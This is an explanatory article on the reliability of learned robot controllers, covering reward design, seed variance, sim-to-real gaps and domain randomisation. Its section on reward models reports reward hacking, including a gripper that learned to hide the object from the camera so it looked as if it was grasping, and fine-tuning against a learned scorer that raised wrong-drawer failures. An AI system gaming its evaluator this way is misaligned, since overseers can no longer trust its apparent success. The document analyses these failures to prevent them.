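# How reliable are learned robot controllers? Failures of deep reinforcement learning and language models in motion control, and methods that learn from failure

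## How learned policies move a robot, and what reliability means

A robot controller is the software that turns sensor readings into motor commands. For decades engineers wrote controllers by hand, using equations that describe the machine and its surroundings. Many robots now run learned controllers, which are neural networks trained by trial and error in a simulator or by copying recorded demonstrations. Roboticists call a learned controller a policy, meaning a function from what the robot senses to what it does next.

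At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, well under the human world record. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) compared that race with a result from the startup Physical Intelligence, whose robots attempted simple household jobs such as peeling an orange. They succeeded 52% of the time, and on almost every job they took four to ten times as long as a person. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) distinguishes capability, which a good demonstration can establish, from reliability, and argues that more training data alone won't make policies reliable.

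### One control cycle

A robot with feedback repeats one loop while it runs. Sensors measure its body and surroundings, a model selects an action, a controller computes motor commands, and actuators apply them (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026, *Physical AI*). The next sensor readings show what happened.

Walking makes a good first example. The Unitree H1-2 is a humanoid with 27 joints, twelve of which it needs for walking. In *Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network* (2026), a neural network puts out a target position for each of those twelve joints, fifty times a second. The network doesn't set the motor torques itself. A much simpler routine, a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, does that:

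$$\tau = k_p(q_{\text{ref}} - q) + k_d(\dot q_{\text{ref}} - \dot q)$$

$q$ and $\dot q$ are the joint's measured position and velocity, $q_{\text{ref}}$ is the network's target, and $\tau$ is the torque. The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring of stiffness $k_p$. The researchers set the target velocity $\dot q_{\text{ref}}$ to zero, so the second term acts as a damper.

The PD loop often runs far faster than the network. The Ultra Mobility Vehicle, a bicycle robot that balances and jumps, has policies that make 50 decisions a second (50 Hz) and PD controllers that run at 8,000 Hz, so each decision is followed by 160 torque corrections. *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (2026) reports that the PD controllers ran at only 200 Hz during training in simulation, or four corrections per decision. This mismatch is a small part of the simulation-to-reality gap,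 the differences between a simulator and the physical robot that make a policy behave worse on hardware.

Policies that work from camera images and a written instruction need much larger networks, which run more slowly. *UniFS* (2026) puts the end-to-end rate of large policies at 1–10 Hz. To keep the arm moving between predictions, most of them predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, in a single pass. In an example from *VLALagBench* (2026), the model predicts ten actions and the robot executes five before a new chunk replaces the rest. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) lists Nvidia's humanoid model GR00T N1 as needing 64 milliseconds to compute a chunk of 16 actions, which last about 130 milliseconds at its stated rate of 120 actions a second.

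Chunking makes the robot spend part of every chunk acting on an old image. The PD loop still corrects a joint that lags behind its target, but if somebody moves the cup, the robot doesn't respond until the next chunk arrives.

Some companies stack networks that run at different speeds. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a slow network that interprets the scene and the instruction, a faster one that turns camera images and touch into joint targets at 200 Hz, and a third, with 10 million parameters, that handles balance and contact at 1,000 Hz. In this system, a learned network does much of the fast tracking that a PD routine does on the H1-2.

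### How a policy learns

In reinforcement learning, nobody shows the robot what to do. The designer writes a reward, a number that tells the learner how good each step was, and an algorithm searches for the policy that collects the most of it. Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) does this with a neural network as the policy. At step $k$ the robot is in state $s_k$ (joint angles, velocities, contacts), takes action $a_k$, receives reward $r(s_k, a_k)$ and moves to a new state. The objective is the expected total over a whole attempt, or rollout:

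$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k} \gamma^k\, r(s_k, a_k)\Big]$$

Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, write the same objective in terms of costs to minimise. The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and fifty steps a second, a reward two seconds away counts for a bit over a third of an immediate one, so the choice of $\gamma$ roughly determines how far ahead the controller will plan.

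Most of these algorithms train a second network alongside the policy to learn a value function $V(s)$, an estimate of how much reward will follow from state $s$. After each step, the algorithm computes $\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, where $s'$ is the new state. If $\delta$ is positive, the step turned out better than $V$ predicted, so the algorithm makes that action more probable and raises $V(s)$ slightly. Averaged over many tries, $\delta$ estimates the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than what the policy normally achieves from $s$.

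Training takes many steps. The walking expert behind the H1-2 work trained in 4,096 simulated copies of the robot at once, for about 300 million steps in total. At 50 Hz, that is about 69 days of walking, or about 24 minutes per copy. The policy earned reward for matching a commanded velocity and lost reward for undesirable motion, and a simulated robot that fell onto its base had to start over. Designers usually also add domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics so that the policy tolerates differences in them.

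Imitation learning doesn't use a reward. Someone collects demonstrations, usually by steering the robot remotely, and training adjusts the network until its output for each recorded observation matches the demonstrator's action. Fifty demonstrations can be enough for one fine two-handed skill. Demonstrations can also come from another controller, as with the H1-2 network described above, which learned from recordings of the deep-RL expert. The training error measures how closely the network copies the demonstrator's actions in the recorded situations, not whether the robot completes the task. Small mistakes can add up and carry the robot into situations nobody recorded, a problem called compounding error.

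A vision-language-action model (VLA) is trained mostly by imitation learning, but it starts as a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the web. Further training on robot data enables it to turn camera images and an instruction into actions. RT-2, the 2023 model that introduced the name, output its actions as text tokens, just as a chatbot outputs words. Leading systems now more often use a separate "action expert", attached to the vision-language model, that produces continuous motions by flow matching.

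Flow matching is easier than it sounds. Take a demonstrated action chunk $a$ and some random noise $\epsilon$, and blend them:

$$x_\tau = \tau\epsilon + (1-\tau)a$$

(This $\tau$ is a blending weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the torque above.) The network learns to predict $\epsilon - a$, the direction from the action to the noise, given the blend, the camera images and the instruction. On the robot, generation starts from pure noise and takes small steps against the predicted direction until it produces a usable chunk. Fewer steps make this faster, and Tommoro Robotics (2026), in *Habilis-β*, trained a second network to do in two steps what the first did in ten or more.

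These models are trained on a large amount of robot data by the field's standards. Kadam and Parsa give about 10,000 hours for π0, an influential VLA from Physical Intelligence. They also report that, for its successor π0.5, robot data from other machines and other homes mattered for performance in unfamiliar homes. Web data mainly helped with objects missing from the robot data, and its effect on overall task success was not statistically significant. So web pretraining helps a robot recognise an odd-looking mug, but it is much less clear whether it helps the robot hold on to it.

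### Three jobs for a language model

News reports often describe three arrangements as "a language model controls a robot", even though they fail in different ways.

A language model can write the controller. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), general chat models wrote Python programs that map sensor readings to motor commands. In another test, the models had four hours and a graphics processor to train a deep-RL policy, and they designed the reward themselves. In both cases the language model finishes its work before the final run, so the robot runs an ordinary program or a small network, which can be as fast as any other.

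Alternatively, the language model can itself be the policy. With no robot-specific training, it reads the sensor data, outputs a motion, waits for the result and then outputs the next one. Berman and colleagues estimated that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time requires about 83 decisions a second, but their models made only 0.2 to 0.4, so they paused the simulator while the models computed. The Galbot Team (2026) also paused the simulator when testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*. Thirty seconds of simulated locomotion took 250 calls averaging 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours of computing.

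It would be a mistake to write the approach off for that reason, since an arm bolted to a table won't fall over while it waits. On RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of arm tasks, *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports a 22.5% success rate for GPT-6 Astra, above all 40 policies on the public leaderboard, the best of which reached 19.3%. (Both numbers are low, which is its own piece of information about the state of the field.)

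The third job is to be the backbone of a VLA. The language model's weights become part of a new network, which is not used for chat and whose behavior changes with further training on robot data. Some systems combine these jobs, for instance by using a chat model to supervise a VLA and determine when to override it.

### What classical control can prove

Classical control starts from a model, a set of equations for how the robot's state changes when the motors push. Model predictive control (MPC) is the most successful version for legged robots. At every time step, it uses the model to simulate a short stretch of the future, finds the motor commands that minimise a stated objective function without breaking stated limits, and applies only the first of them. Reiter and colleagues note that MPC can guarantee that the robot respects its limits, though the guarantee is relative to the model it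 uses.

Engineers can sometimes go further and prove stability, meaning that the robot returns to where it should be after a disturbance. The standard tool is a Lyapunov function, a quantity resembling energy that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and falling along every path the system can take. The PD controller makes a small example. Take a single joint with inertia $I$, no gravity, no friction and a fixed target, and define

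$$V = \tfrac{1}{2} I \dot q^2 + \tfrac{1}{2} k_p (q - q_{\text{ref}})^2$$

Differentiating $V$ and substituting the PD law gives $\dot V = -k_d \dot q^2$, so $V$ falls whenever the joint moves. The joint can't settle away from the target because the spring term would push it off again. This argument covers every starting position, and its assumptions are explicit, so an engineer who doubts the "no gravity" assumption can add gravity to the model.

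The argument holds only while $q_{\text{ref}}$ is constant. A policy that changes the target fifty times a second can add energy with each change, and whether the whole robot stays upright depends on the sequence of targets. A network with thousands to billions of parameters produces that sequence, and none of those parameters corresponds to a physical assumption that someone could check. Training doesn't guarantee stability because, as *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) states, networks train on a finite set of samples, while stability has to hold continuously over the entire domain.

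Proofs about neural networks are still possible. One family of methods trains the controller together with a second network that serves as its Lyapunov function, while a solver searches for states that violate the conditions and adds them to the training data. If the solver shows that no such states remain, the guarantee covers every state in a specified region, as in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025). But exact verification is hard to scale to large state spaces and deeper networks, as *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) acknowledges. A VLA is harder still to verify, because a proof would also need equations for how the camera image depends on the state of the kitchen.

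Classical guarantees also have a weakness, because they hold only for the model of the robot and its surroundings. *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out that MPC for legged robots typically relies on simplified dynamics, which limits its accuracy where contact with the world matters most. A walking robot can satisfy every constraint in the model and still slip on a wet floor. Deep RL became popular for legged robots largely because simulators can include the complex contacts that simplified models leave out. Engineers who use it get better behaviour in many situations, but they can no longer state in advance which situations those are.

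### Senses of reliability

Without a proof, evidence about a policy comes from running it, and is usually summarized as a success rate, the share of attempts that meet a task's stated criterion. Suppose a robot succeeds on 98% of attempts and makes 20 attempts an hour. On average, it fails $20 \times 0.02 = 0.4$ times an hour, or once every two and a half hours. If failures are independent, the chance of no failures in an eight-hour shift of 160 attempts is $0.98^{160}$, or about 4%. Reducing failures to an average of one per forty-hour week would require a success rate of 99.875%.

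Failures per hour therefore depend on speed as much as on success rate. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes humanoids loading parts at the Chinese bearing maker ZhaoFeng Mechanical with a success rate above 98% and a cycle of 35 to 40 seconds. At exactly 98%, a robot working nonstop at that pace would fail about twice an hour, five times as often as the robot in the example. Tommoro Robotics measured this effect by running policies continuously for an hour in simulation. Its own model failed on 21.5% of attempts and π0.5 on 52.2%, but their mean times between interventions were much closer, at 39 and 30.5 seconds, presumably because Tommoro's model was faster and made many more attempts.

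The assumption that failures are independent is also doubtful. Most tests reset the scene carefully before every attempt, but a working robot starts each attempt with the scene as the last attempt left it. Tommoro Robotics found that the performance of policies with a high single-attempt success rate could deteriorate rapidly when they had to repeat the task.

Figure's targets for its humanoids at a BMW plant show two measures pulling apart inside one specification. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* lists an 84-second cycle, correct placement in more than 99% of cycles, and zero human interventions per shift. A ten-hour shift holds about 430 such cycles, so a robot could misplace parts four times and still meet the placement target. It would meet the intervention target only if it put all four right by itself. (Figure gives totals for the deployment, over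 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours, but no achieved figure for either target.)

An average can also hide where the failures are. A policy with 98% success might fail at random one time in fifty, or it might always succeed with the box in 49 of 50 positions and always fail in the last one. A customer whose shelf puts the box in that last position would have a robot that never works. Lyapunov proofs address reliability in the sense of worst-case behaviour within stated conditions, and an average gives almost no information about that. Agia lists object shape and position, lighting, and the wording of the instruction among the changes to which VLAs remain highly sensitive, so a success rate describes a policy only under its test conditions. When Figure took its Helix 2.5 model into 30 homes where it had not trained, the robots completed 56% of whole tasks, according to Market Business News'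 *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

Failures also differ in how much harm they do. A robot that drops a towel can pick it up, but when a humanoid drops a pan of hot oil or falls on someone, no success rate can offset that one failure. Gao and colleagues therefore separate safety, which they define as keeping risks within stated limits, from robustness, which is maintaining task performance under disturbances. The two can conflict. A robot that stops and calls for help whenever its readings look odd will score badly on interventions but may be safer. Harm also depends on things outside the policy. BMW put up additional barriers and partitions around Figure's robots, which reduce the harm a fall can do without making a fall less likely.

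## How deep reinforcement learning controllers fail

### Rewards that pay for the wrong behaviour

A deep-RL policy can be faulty before it reaches a robot, because the behaviour that collects the most reward may not be the one the designer intended.

Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, shows how little it takes. A simulated humanoid had to follow a commanded speed $c$, and the reward had a form that many walking projects use:

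$$r = e^{-(c-v)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $v$ is the robot's actual speed and $\sigma$ is 0.5 m/s. When the command is to stand still, the reward is 1 at rest and 0.85 at a drift of 0.2 m/s. The curve is almost flat near its peak, so a drift of 1 cm/s lowers the reward by only 0.0004. If stepping slightly forward makes balancing even a little easier, drifting increases the total reward. Bora's policy crept forward every time it was commanded to stand. A penalty proportional to speed, which isn't flat at zero, cut the drift to between 1 and 4 cm/s.

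A reward can also leave out something that matters. For rough terrain, Bora removed the penalty on twisting the waist, and the policy turned the waist to its 45° limit and held it there on every step. This policy had better training statistics than the corrected one, with a mean reward of 27.4 against 25.7 and falls at 2.8% against 5.3%. The twist may help this robot balance, but it is not how people want a humanoid to walk. All of this evidence comes from one simulated robot and one continuous line of training, so it shows that such faults happen but not how often.

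Designers usually respond to unwanted behaviour by adding a penalty, but the penalty can produce a new unwanted behaviour. If the penalty for falling is large and the obstacle is hard, a policy may earn the most reward by not attempting it. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) reports that a policy trained from scratch tends to halt in front of stepping stones and balance beams. In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid to copy human jumps, and early policies stayed on the ground, which avoided the penalties for landing badly. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 methods for multi-fingered robot hands, describes a system that was meant to rotate an object but learned to hold it still, because a penalty on unwanted rotation applied from the start of training.

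The weights on the reward terms matter as much as the terms themselves. In *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond* (2025), a robot meant to roll like a wheel hopped like a frog when the reward for heading towards the goal dominated, and rocked in place when the reward for spinning dominated.

In two of these cases, the fix was to make training stricter over time. The hand's designers set the penalty to zero at first and increased it gradually. For the jumps, Gao's team at first ended an attempt only if the robot strayed 1.5 metres from the reference motion, then tightened the limit to 0.3 metres, so that the policy could learn to balance before it had to be accurate. The parkour robot's problem was harder to fix because the usual remedy, a reward for getting closer to a goal position, requires a running estimate of the robot's own position, which it didn't have.

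Leaving out a penalty can cause failures on hardware that don't appear in simulation. *Learning a Vision-Based Footstep Planner for Hierarchical Walking Control* (2025) reports that without a penalty for stepping near edges, the robot placed its feet close to the edges of stairs, which worked in simulation but led to frequent slips on the real machine. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) measured the same effect for a humanoid crossing a deep gap. In simulation, the policy with an edge penalty succeeded 100% of the time and the policy without one 99.94%. On hardware, the policy with the penalty succeeded in 8 of 10 trials and the policy without it in 3 of 10. With so few trials, a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the two policies were equally good.

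### A reward model and the wrong drawer

Rewards for handling objects are harder to write, because the robot has to determine from a camera image whether, for example, the right drawer is open. Many teams now use a learned reward model, a network that scores a video of the attempt against the written instruction. These models are vulnerable to an old trick, in which the robot only appears to succeed on camera. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes a first-hand account of a gripper that learned to hold itself between the camera and the object, so that it looked as if it was grasping the object.

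In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured a subtler version on a physical arm. They took a policy that sometimes opened the middle drawer and fine-tuned it in simulation with RL, using the score from a reward model called Robometer as the reward. For comparison, they also trained with the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer had opened as the reward. They then ran the policies on a Franka arm, with 120 trials for each row below.

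| Reward used in fine-tuning | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of success | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on altered images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer nearly tripled with Robometer, even though the success rate looked good. The 95% interval for the gap between Robometer and the simulator's record runs from about 4 to 25 percentage points, so the size of the effect on hardware is uncertain. In simulation, where Luo and colleagues could run far more attempts, the gap was about 8 points across all eight training runs against Robometer combined.

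The explanation takes one formula. Fine-tuning of this sort usually penalises the policy for moving far from its starting point $\pi_0$. Under that penalty, the best possible policy reweights each rollout $x$ by its reward:

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is. An outcome becomes more common if it scores higher than the attempts it replaces. Most of the starting policy's failures made hardly any progress and scored close to zero. Opening the wrong drawer looks like progress, and Robometer scored it almost as highly as success. So training turned feeble attempts into successes and into wrong-drawer failures at the same time.

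Checking the reward model's accuracy beforehand wouldn't have helped much. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was moving the wrong drawer, which is close to chance. The many easy failures raised the average. A better check is to group the starting policy's rollouts by outcome and see which kinds of failure score higher than the attempts they could replace. Luo and colleagues ran this check in nine studies, and its prediction was correct in all of them. Their fix, shown in the last row of the table, was to rescore each attempt on images redrawn with every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its original place, so that moving the wrong drawer earned no reward.

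Published papers probably understate how common such faults are, since designers fix most of them before publication. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) argues that the successes of legged robots took a lot of trial and error in reward tuning, and that papers often don't describe it. Even the final reward can be uncertain. Abuelsamen compared papers on robot hands with their released code and found that eight papers stated a different value or term. In one case, the code set to zero a reward term that the paper gave a positive weight. Some teams now have language models write the reward, which a later section covers.

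### The same code, a different policy

Even when the reward is right, two training runs that differ only in the seed can produce policies that behave differently. The seed is a number that determines the network's random initial weights and the random actions used to explore.

Henderson and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), trained leading algorithms on simulated robot tasks, changing only the random seed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the learning curves of some seeds didn't overlap at all, so a lucky seed could make one algorithm look better than another. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal and colleagues reanalysed results on Atari games and found that several widely cited improvements vanished or reversed once they accounted for uncertainty. They recommended reporting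 interval estimates, along with an average that discards the best and worst quarter of runs.

*CRAX* (2026) ran 20 seeds on each of eight simulated robot tasks. With three seeds, the ranking of the methods was unclear for most of training. Averaged over tasks, the width of the confidence interval fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. Further seeds narrowed it less. On two tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three because the first three runs gave similar results by chance.

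Recent robot papers vary in how many training runs they use. *RANDPOL* (2025) aggregates five runs per algorithm for a four-legged robot in simulation, and evaluates the physical robot separately. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) averages its learning curves over ten runs. Testing policies from several seeds on hardware takes more work, but Luo and colleagues did it, with three training runs per reward and 40 trials for each.

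Random seeds affect a controller's performance more on hardware than in simulation. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an arm to put a peg in a hole. With some seeds, the arm learned to turn the peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it again, which works with a simulator's perfect timing but is prone to fail on a real gripper. The researchers trained policies from several seeds, tested each in simulation with random errors added to its actions, and deployed the one that coped best. This is a sensible way to get one working robot, but the published success rate applies to the whole procedure of training several policies and picking one, so someone who runs the code once may get a policy that drops the peg.

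Imitation learning has the same problem. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) trained a small VLA four times on the same 50 demonstrations with different seeds, and the four policies succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of 10 attempts on a real arm. With 200 demonstrations, the seeds differed mainly in how often the arm failed to start moving, which happened in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of 10 attempts. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) reports that the error on held-out demonstrations differed by only about 1% between seeds, so nobody could have picked out the good policy without running the robot.

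### Where the simulator and the robot disagree

A policy trained in simulation learns only from the simulator's physics. The most important differences between the simulator and the real robot are in the motors, timing, ground contact and estimates of the robot's own state.

In a basic simulator, a motor delivers the torque that the controller requests. A real motor loses some torque to gear friction, heats up, and can only respond so fast. Small gaps between gear teeth also let the joint move slightly before the motor can push back. If the simulated motors are stronger than the real ones, a policy may learn a jump that the real robot can't perform. *AGILE* (2026), a workflow for training humanoids, lists the modelling of motors and contacts among its main sources of failure during development, along with policies that demanded motions too aggressive for real motors.

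The size of this gap depends on the robot. *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) ran one learned controller on seven different humanoids. The controller completed every task on all of them, but it tracked commands less accurately than in simulation, and the loss of accuracy varied widely between robots. The full-size Unitree H1-2, the robot in the earlier walking example, was among the worst. The researchers blame its higher gear ratios and looser joints.

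A delay between computing an action and carrying it out makes a robot shake. When the robot tilts left, the policy responds with a push to the right. If the push arrives late, the robot has already begun swinging right by itself, and the push adds to the swing. The next correction is larger and also late. Training without delay doesn't encourage gentle corrections, so many training set-ups now include a random delay.

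Contact errors make a robot trip or slip. The humanoid Atlas has an ankle linkage with a lot of static friction, and *HuMBLE* (2026) describes learned gaits whose ankles didn't yield when the foot landed. This caused no problems on the simulator's flat floor, but on real ground the robot often stumbled when a foot landed at an unexpected angle, so the team made the simulated ground rough. A policy trained on ground with too much friction relies on traction that the real floor doesn't provide, and the robot slides and falls.

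Finally, a simulator provides the robot's exact tilt and speed, while a real robot has to estimate them. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* that joint sensors now have negligible error, but estimates of the body's orientation have significant errors from noisy inertial sensors and imperfect models. These errors drift slowly instead of averaging out. If the estimate wrongly shows a forward lean, the robot will take a step to correct it.

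### Domain randomisation, and what an average hides

The standard response is domain randomisation. Training draws new physics parameters $p$ from a distribution $P$, typically at the start of each attempt, and maximises the average return:

$$J_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim P}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k r(s_k, a_k)\;\Big|\;\pi, p\Big]\right]$$

The inner expectation is the usual RL objective in one simulated world, and the outer one averages over worlds. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical set of ranges for TOCABI, a humanoid weighing about 100 kg. Ground friction and the mass of each body part vary between 0.6 and 1.4 times their nominal values, motor strength varies by up to 20% either way, and the delay can be up to 10 milliseconds. The simulator also pushes the robot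 at random. If the real robot's properties lie within these ranges, the policy has already handled similar conditions in simulation.

The outer average is also the method's weak point. Suppose 1% of the sampled worlds have very slippery floors. A fast policy earns a reward of 1 in every other world but always falls on the slippery floors and earns 0 there, so its average is 0.99. A slower policy never falls and earns 0.98 everywhere. Training selects the fast policy, which has a 99% success rate in simulation but will fall on every attempt in a building with slippery floors.

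More samples don't fix this, because the average is already accurate. Breaking the results down by condition helps. *Terrain Traversal Without Motion Priors* (2026) tested a simulated humanoid 20 times on each of five kinds of terrain. The humanoid succeeded in 98 of the 100 attempts, and both failures were on the hurdles. Grouping those results by terrain was easy, but when a dozen physics parameters vary at once, nobody knows in advance which combination to look at.

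One alternative is to train on the bad outcomes. The risk-aware quadruped work mentioned above optimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst share of attempts, here the worst quarter. In the example, the brisk policy's falls make up 1% of all attempts but 4% of the worst quarter. Its CVaR is therefore 0.96, while the careful policy's is still 0.98, so the careful policy is now preferred. The drawback is that attempts that go well contribute less to learning. The researchers found that two rival algorithms with the same objective tended to learn less from successes for this reason.

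Averaging can also undermine safety limits. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs an example in which all the simulated environments are arbitrarily close to the real system, yet the policy with the highest reward still breaks a safety limit on the real system. This happens partly because the limit applies only to the average cost, and partly because the highest-reward behaviour is often right at the edge of what the limit allows, so even a tiny error in the simulator can push it over.

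Widening the randomisation ranges can also make a controller worse. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy that has to survive very different worlds may move cautiously in all of them and lose speed and precision on the real robot. The book recommends measuring the robot first and randomising only what remains uncertain. Randomisation does not always help, and in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), randomising the motor gains brought no clear benefit on the real machine. Randomising over the wrong range can be worse than not randomising. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) describes a walking robot that lifts its body too high and tips over when trained with too heavy a simulated load. When trained with too light a load, it crouches and its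 feet are more likely to hit things. Both policies walk in simulation, so the usual check on total reward does not reveal the problem.

### What no range contains

Randomisation can only vary what the simulator has a setting for. Cha and colleagues make this precise. Changing the masses, friction or damping in a simulator has the same effect as leaving them alone and adding an extra torque at each joint, which depends on the robot's state:

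$$\tau_{\text{DR}}(s;\, p)$$

The simulator's equations fix the form of this function, and randomising $p$ only selects among functions of that form. If a real gearbox has springiness that the simulator doesn't model, no choice of $p$ can reproduce the torque it produces.

They therefore replaced most of the randomised parameters with a small neural network that adds torques to the joints. The network is untrained and gets new random weights at the start of every attempt, so the policy has to cope with a wide variety of strange but consistent disturbances.

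In simulations by Cha and colleagues, the conventional policy completed 94.1% of 2,048 attempts inside its training ranges and 89.5% with ranges 10% wider. The new method completed 99.7% and 98.4%. The gap was larger for effects that neither method had simulated. With springy joints and a commanded speed of 0.8 m/s, the conventional policies fell or stood still, while the new ones walked at 0.36 m/s. On soft, uneven ground with altered feet, all three conventional policies fell within six seconds.

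On the real robot, both methods walked about equally well across the laboratory floor, which was uneven and slippery in places. On a gym mat 6 cm thick and two metres long, the conventional policy fell with every training seed, while the new one stayed up with every seed. The test used three seeds per method and one mat, which is too little data to estimate a success rate. Still, the conventional policy failed to cross the mat even though its simulated score of 94.1% had suggested it was robust.

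### Fitting the simulator to the robot

A team can measure the differences between the simulator and the robot instead of guessing at them. The classical approach, system identification, adjusts the simulator's parameters until its output matches recordings from the robot. Abuelsamen found only one paper on dexterous hands that related how well the simulator fit the recordings to success on hardware. In that paper, the policy trained in the best-fitting simulator grasped the object in 8 of 10 attempts, and the one trained in the worst-fitting simulator never did.

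ASAP, the method of Gao and colleagues, goes beyond the simulator's own parameters. The team first trained a policy to copy human movements in simulation, ran it on a Unitree G1 humanoid and recorded the robot's states and actions. They then replayed the recorded actions in the simulator, where the simulated robot soon drifted away from what the real one had done. A second network, the delta action model $\pi^\Delta$, learned to adjust each action so that the simulated result matched the recording. The corrected simulator is

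$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\; a_t + \pi^\Delta(s_t, a_t)\big)$$

For instance, if the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, the delta model learns to weaken the leg actions, so the simulated robot can no longer make the jump either. The team then fine-tuned the original policy in this more realistic simulation and put it back on the robot without the delta model.

In a test with a second simulator standing in for reality, the correction reduced the drift after one second of replay from 81 mm to 38 mm. On the physical G1, the average error in body position fell by 18% for a kick (from 61.2 to 50.2 mm) and by 30% for a basketball celebration that wasn't in the recordings (from 159 to 112 mm). These results cover two motions, and the hardware comparison included only the uncorrected policy, not system identification or the other methods that ASAP beat in simulation.

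A delta model for all 23 joints would have needed more than 400 recorded clips, but the jumping and kicking overheated the motors during data collection, and two G1 robots broke. The team therefore used 100 clips and corrected only the four ankle joints, where the G1's linkage is hard to simulate.

This approach also works best when the policy already nearly works, because the robot has to do a task reasonably well before anyone can record how it does it. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes this problem with Digit, a two-legged robot whose policy failed at walking backwards. The recordings contained no backward walking, only falls, which are chaotic and hard to reproduce. No simulator setting matched them, and policies fine-tuned in the adjusted simulator failed in the same way as the original.

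### Outside the training range

Even a perfect simulator would cover only the situations that somebody thought to include. When a robot meets a situation outside that set, a model-based controller can at least recompute its plan from its physics model. A learned policy outputs whatever action its network computes and has no built-in way to signal that the situation is new.

Bora describes a policy trained with the humanoid's arms fixed in place. When one of the robot's own arms was later held out to the side, its weight put extra load on a hip joint that was already working hard. The robot toppled over the course of about two seconds, even though nothing had broken.

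Pushes are easier to measure. Bora's policy was trained with random pushes that changed its speed by up to 0.5 m/s. While walking, it fell after 3% of pushes of that size, 27% of pushes twice as strong and 47% of pushes four times as strong. An earlier version of the test gave implausible results, with an 88% fall rate for the weakest push from one side and 50% for the strongest, because all the simulated robots had started together and every push hit them at the same moment in their stride. Adding more robots would have reduced the random variation without correcting this error. Pushing each robot at a random moment corrected it.

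On real terrain, success varies with the course. *ParkourFormer* (2026) tested a Unitree G1 on three combinations of stairs, gaps and slopes that it hadn't trained on, and the robot succeeded in 20, 19 and 16 of 20 trials. Sixteen successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 58% to 92%. *UEREBot* (2026) ran 200 real trials, indoors and outdoors, in which a four-legged robot walked to a goal while dodging fast-moving obstacles. Its three measures of success were 75%, 70% and 64%, all lower than in simulation.

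One cause given for that drop was that the real robot's readings of where obstacles were could be noisy, missing or briefly blocked. A policy can learn to tolerate sensor faults or damage to the robot, but only if training includes them. *FT-WBC* (2026) trains a legged robot with an arm while some of its joints are locked or weakened, so that it practises moving with failed motors.

The effect of gradual wear is harder to isolate because other causes of failure act at the same time. Over months, joints loosen and motors weaken, so the robot matches its simulation less and less. Abuelsamen mentions an older, well-known project on rotating a cube with a robot hand, in which most real trials used a hand with a malfunctioning thumb. The project listed the thumb as one of four possible reasons for its shortfall on hardware and ran no experiment to separate their effects.

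### The record in the field

Despite these failures, learned controllers have become a standard way to make legged robots walk. Their best-known field test is the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, where teams sent robots through real underground environments with demanding terrain. Shi and colleagues credit neural-network controllers with helping the team CERBERUS succeed with its four-legged ANYmal robots. Such terrain reveals the weaknesses of the simplified contact models in hand-designed controllers. A learned policy also needs less computation on the robot than MPC does, because it was optimised beforehand in simulations where the robot stumbled millions of times.

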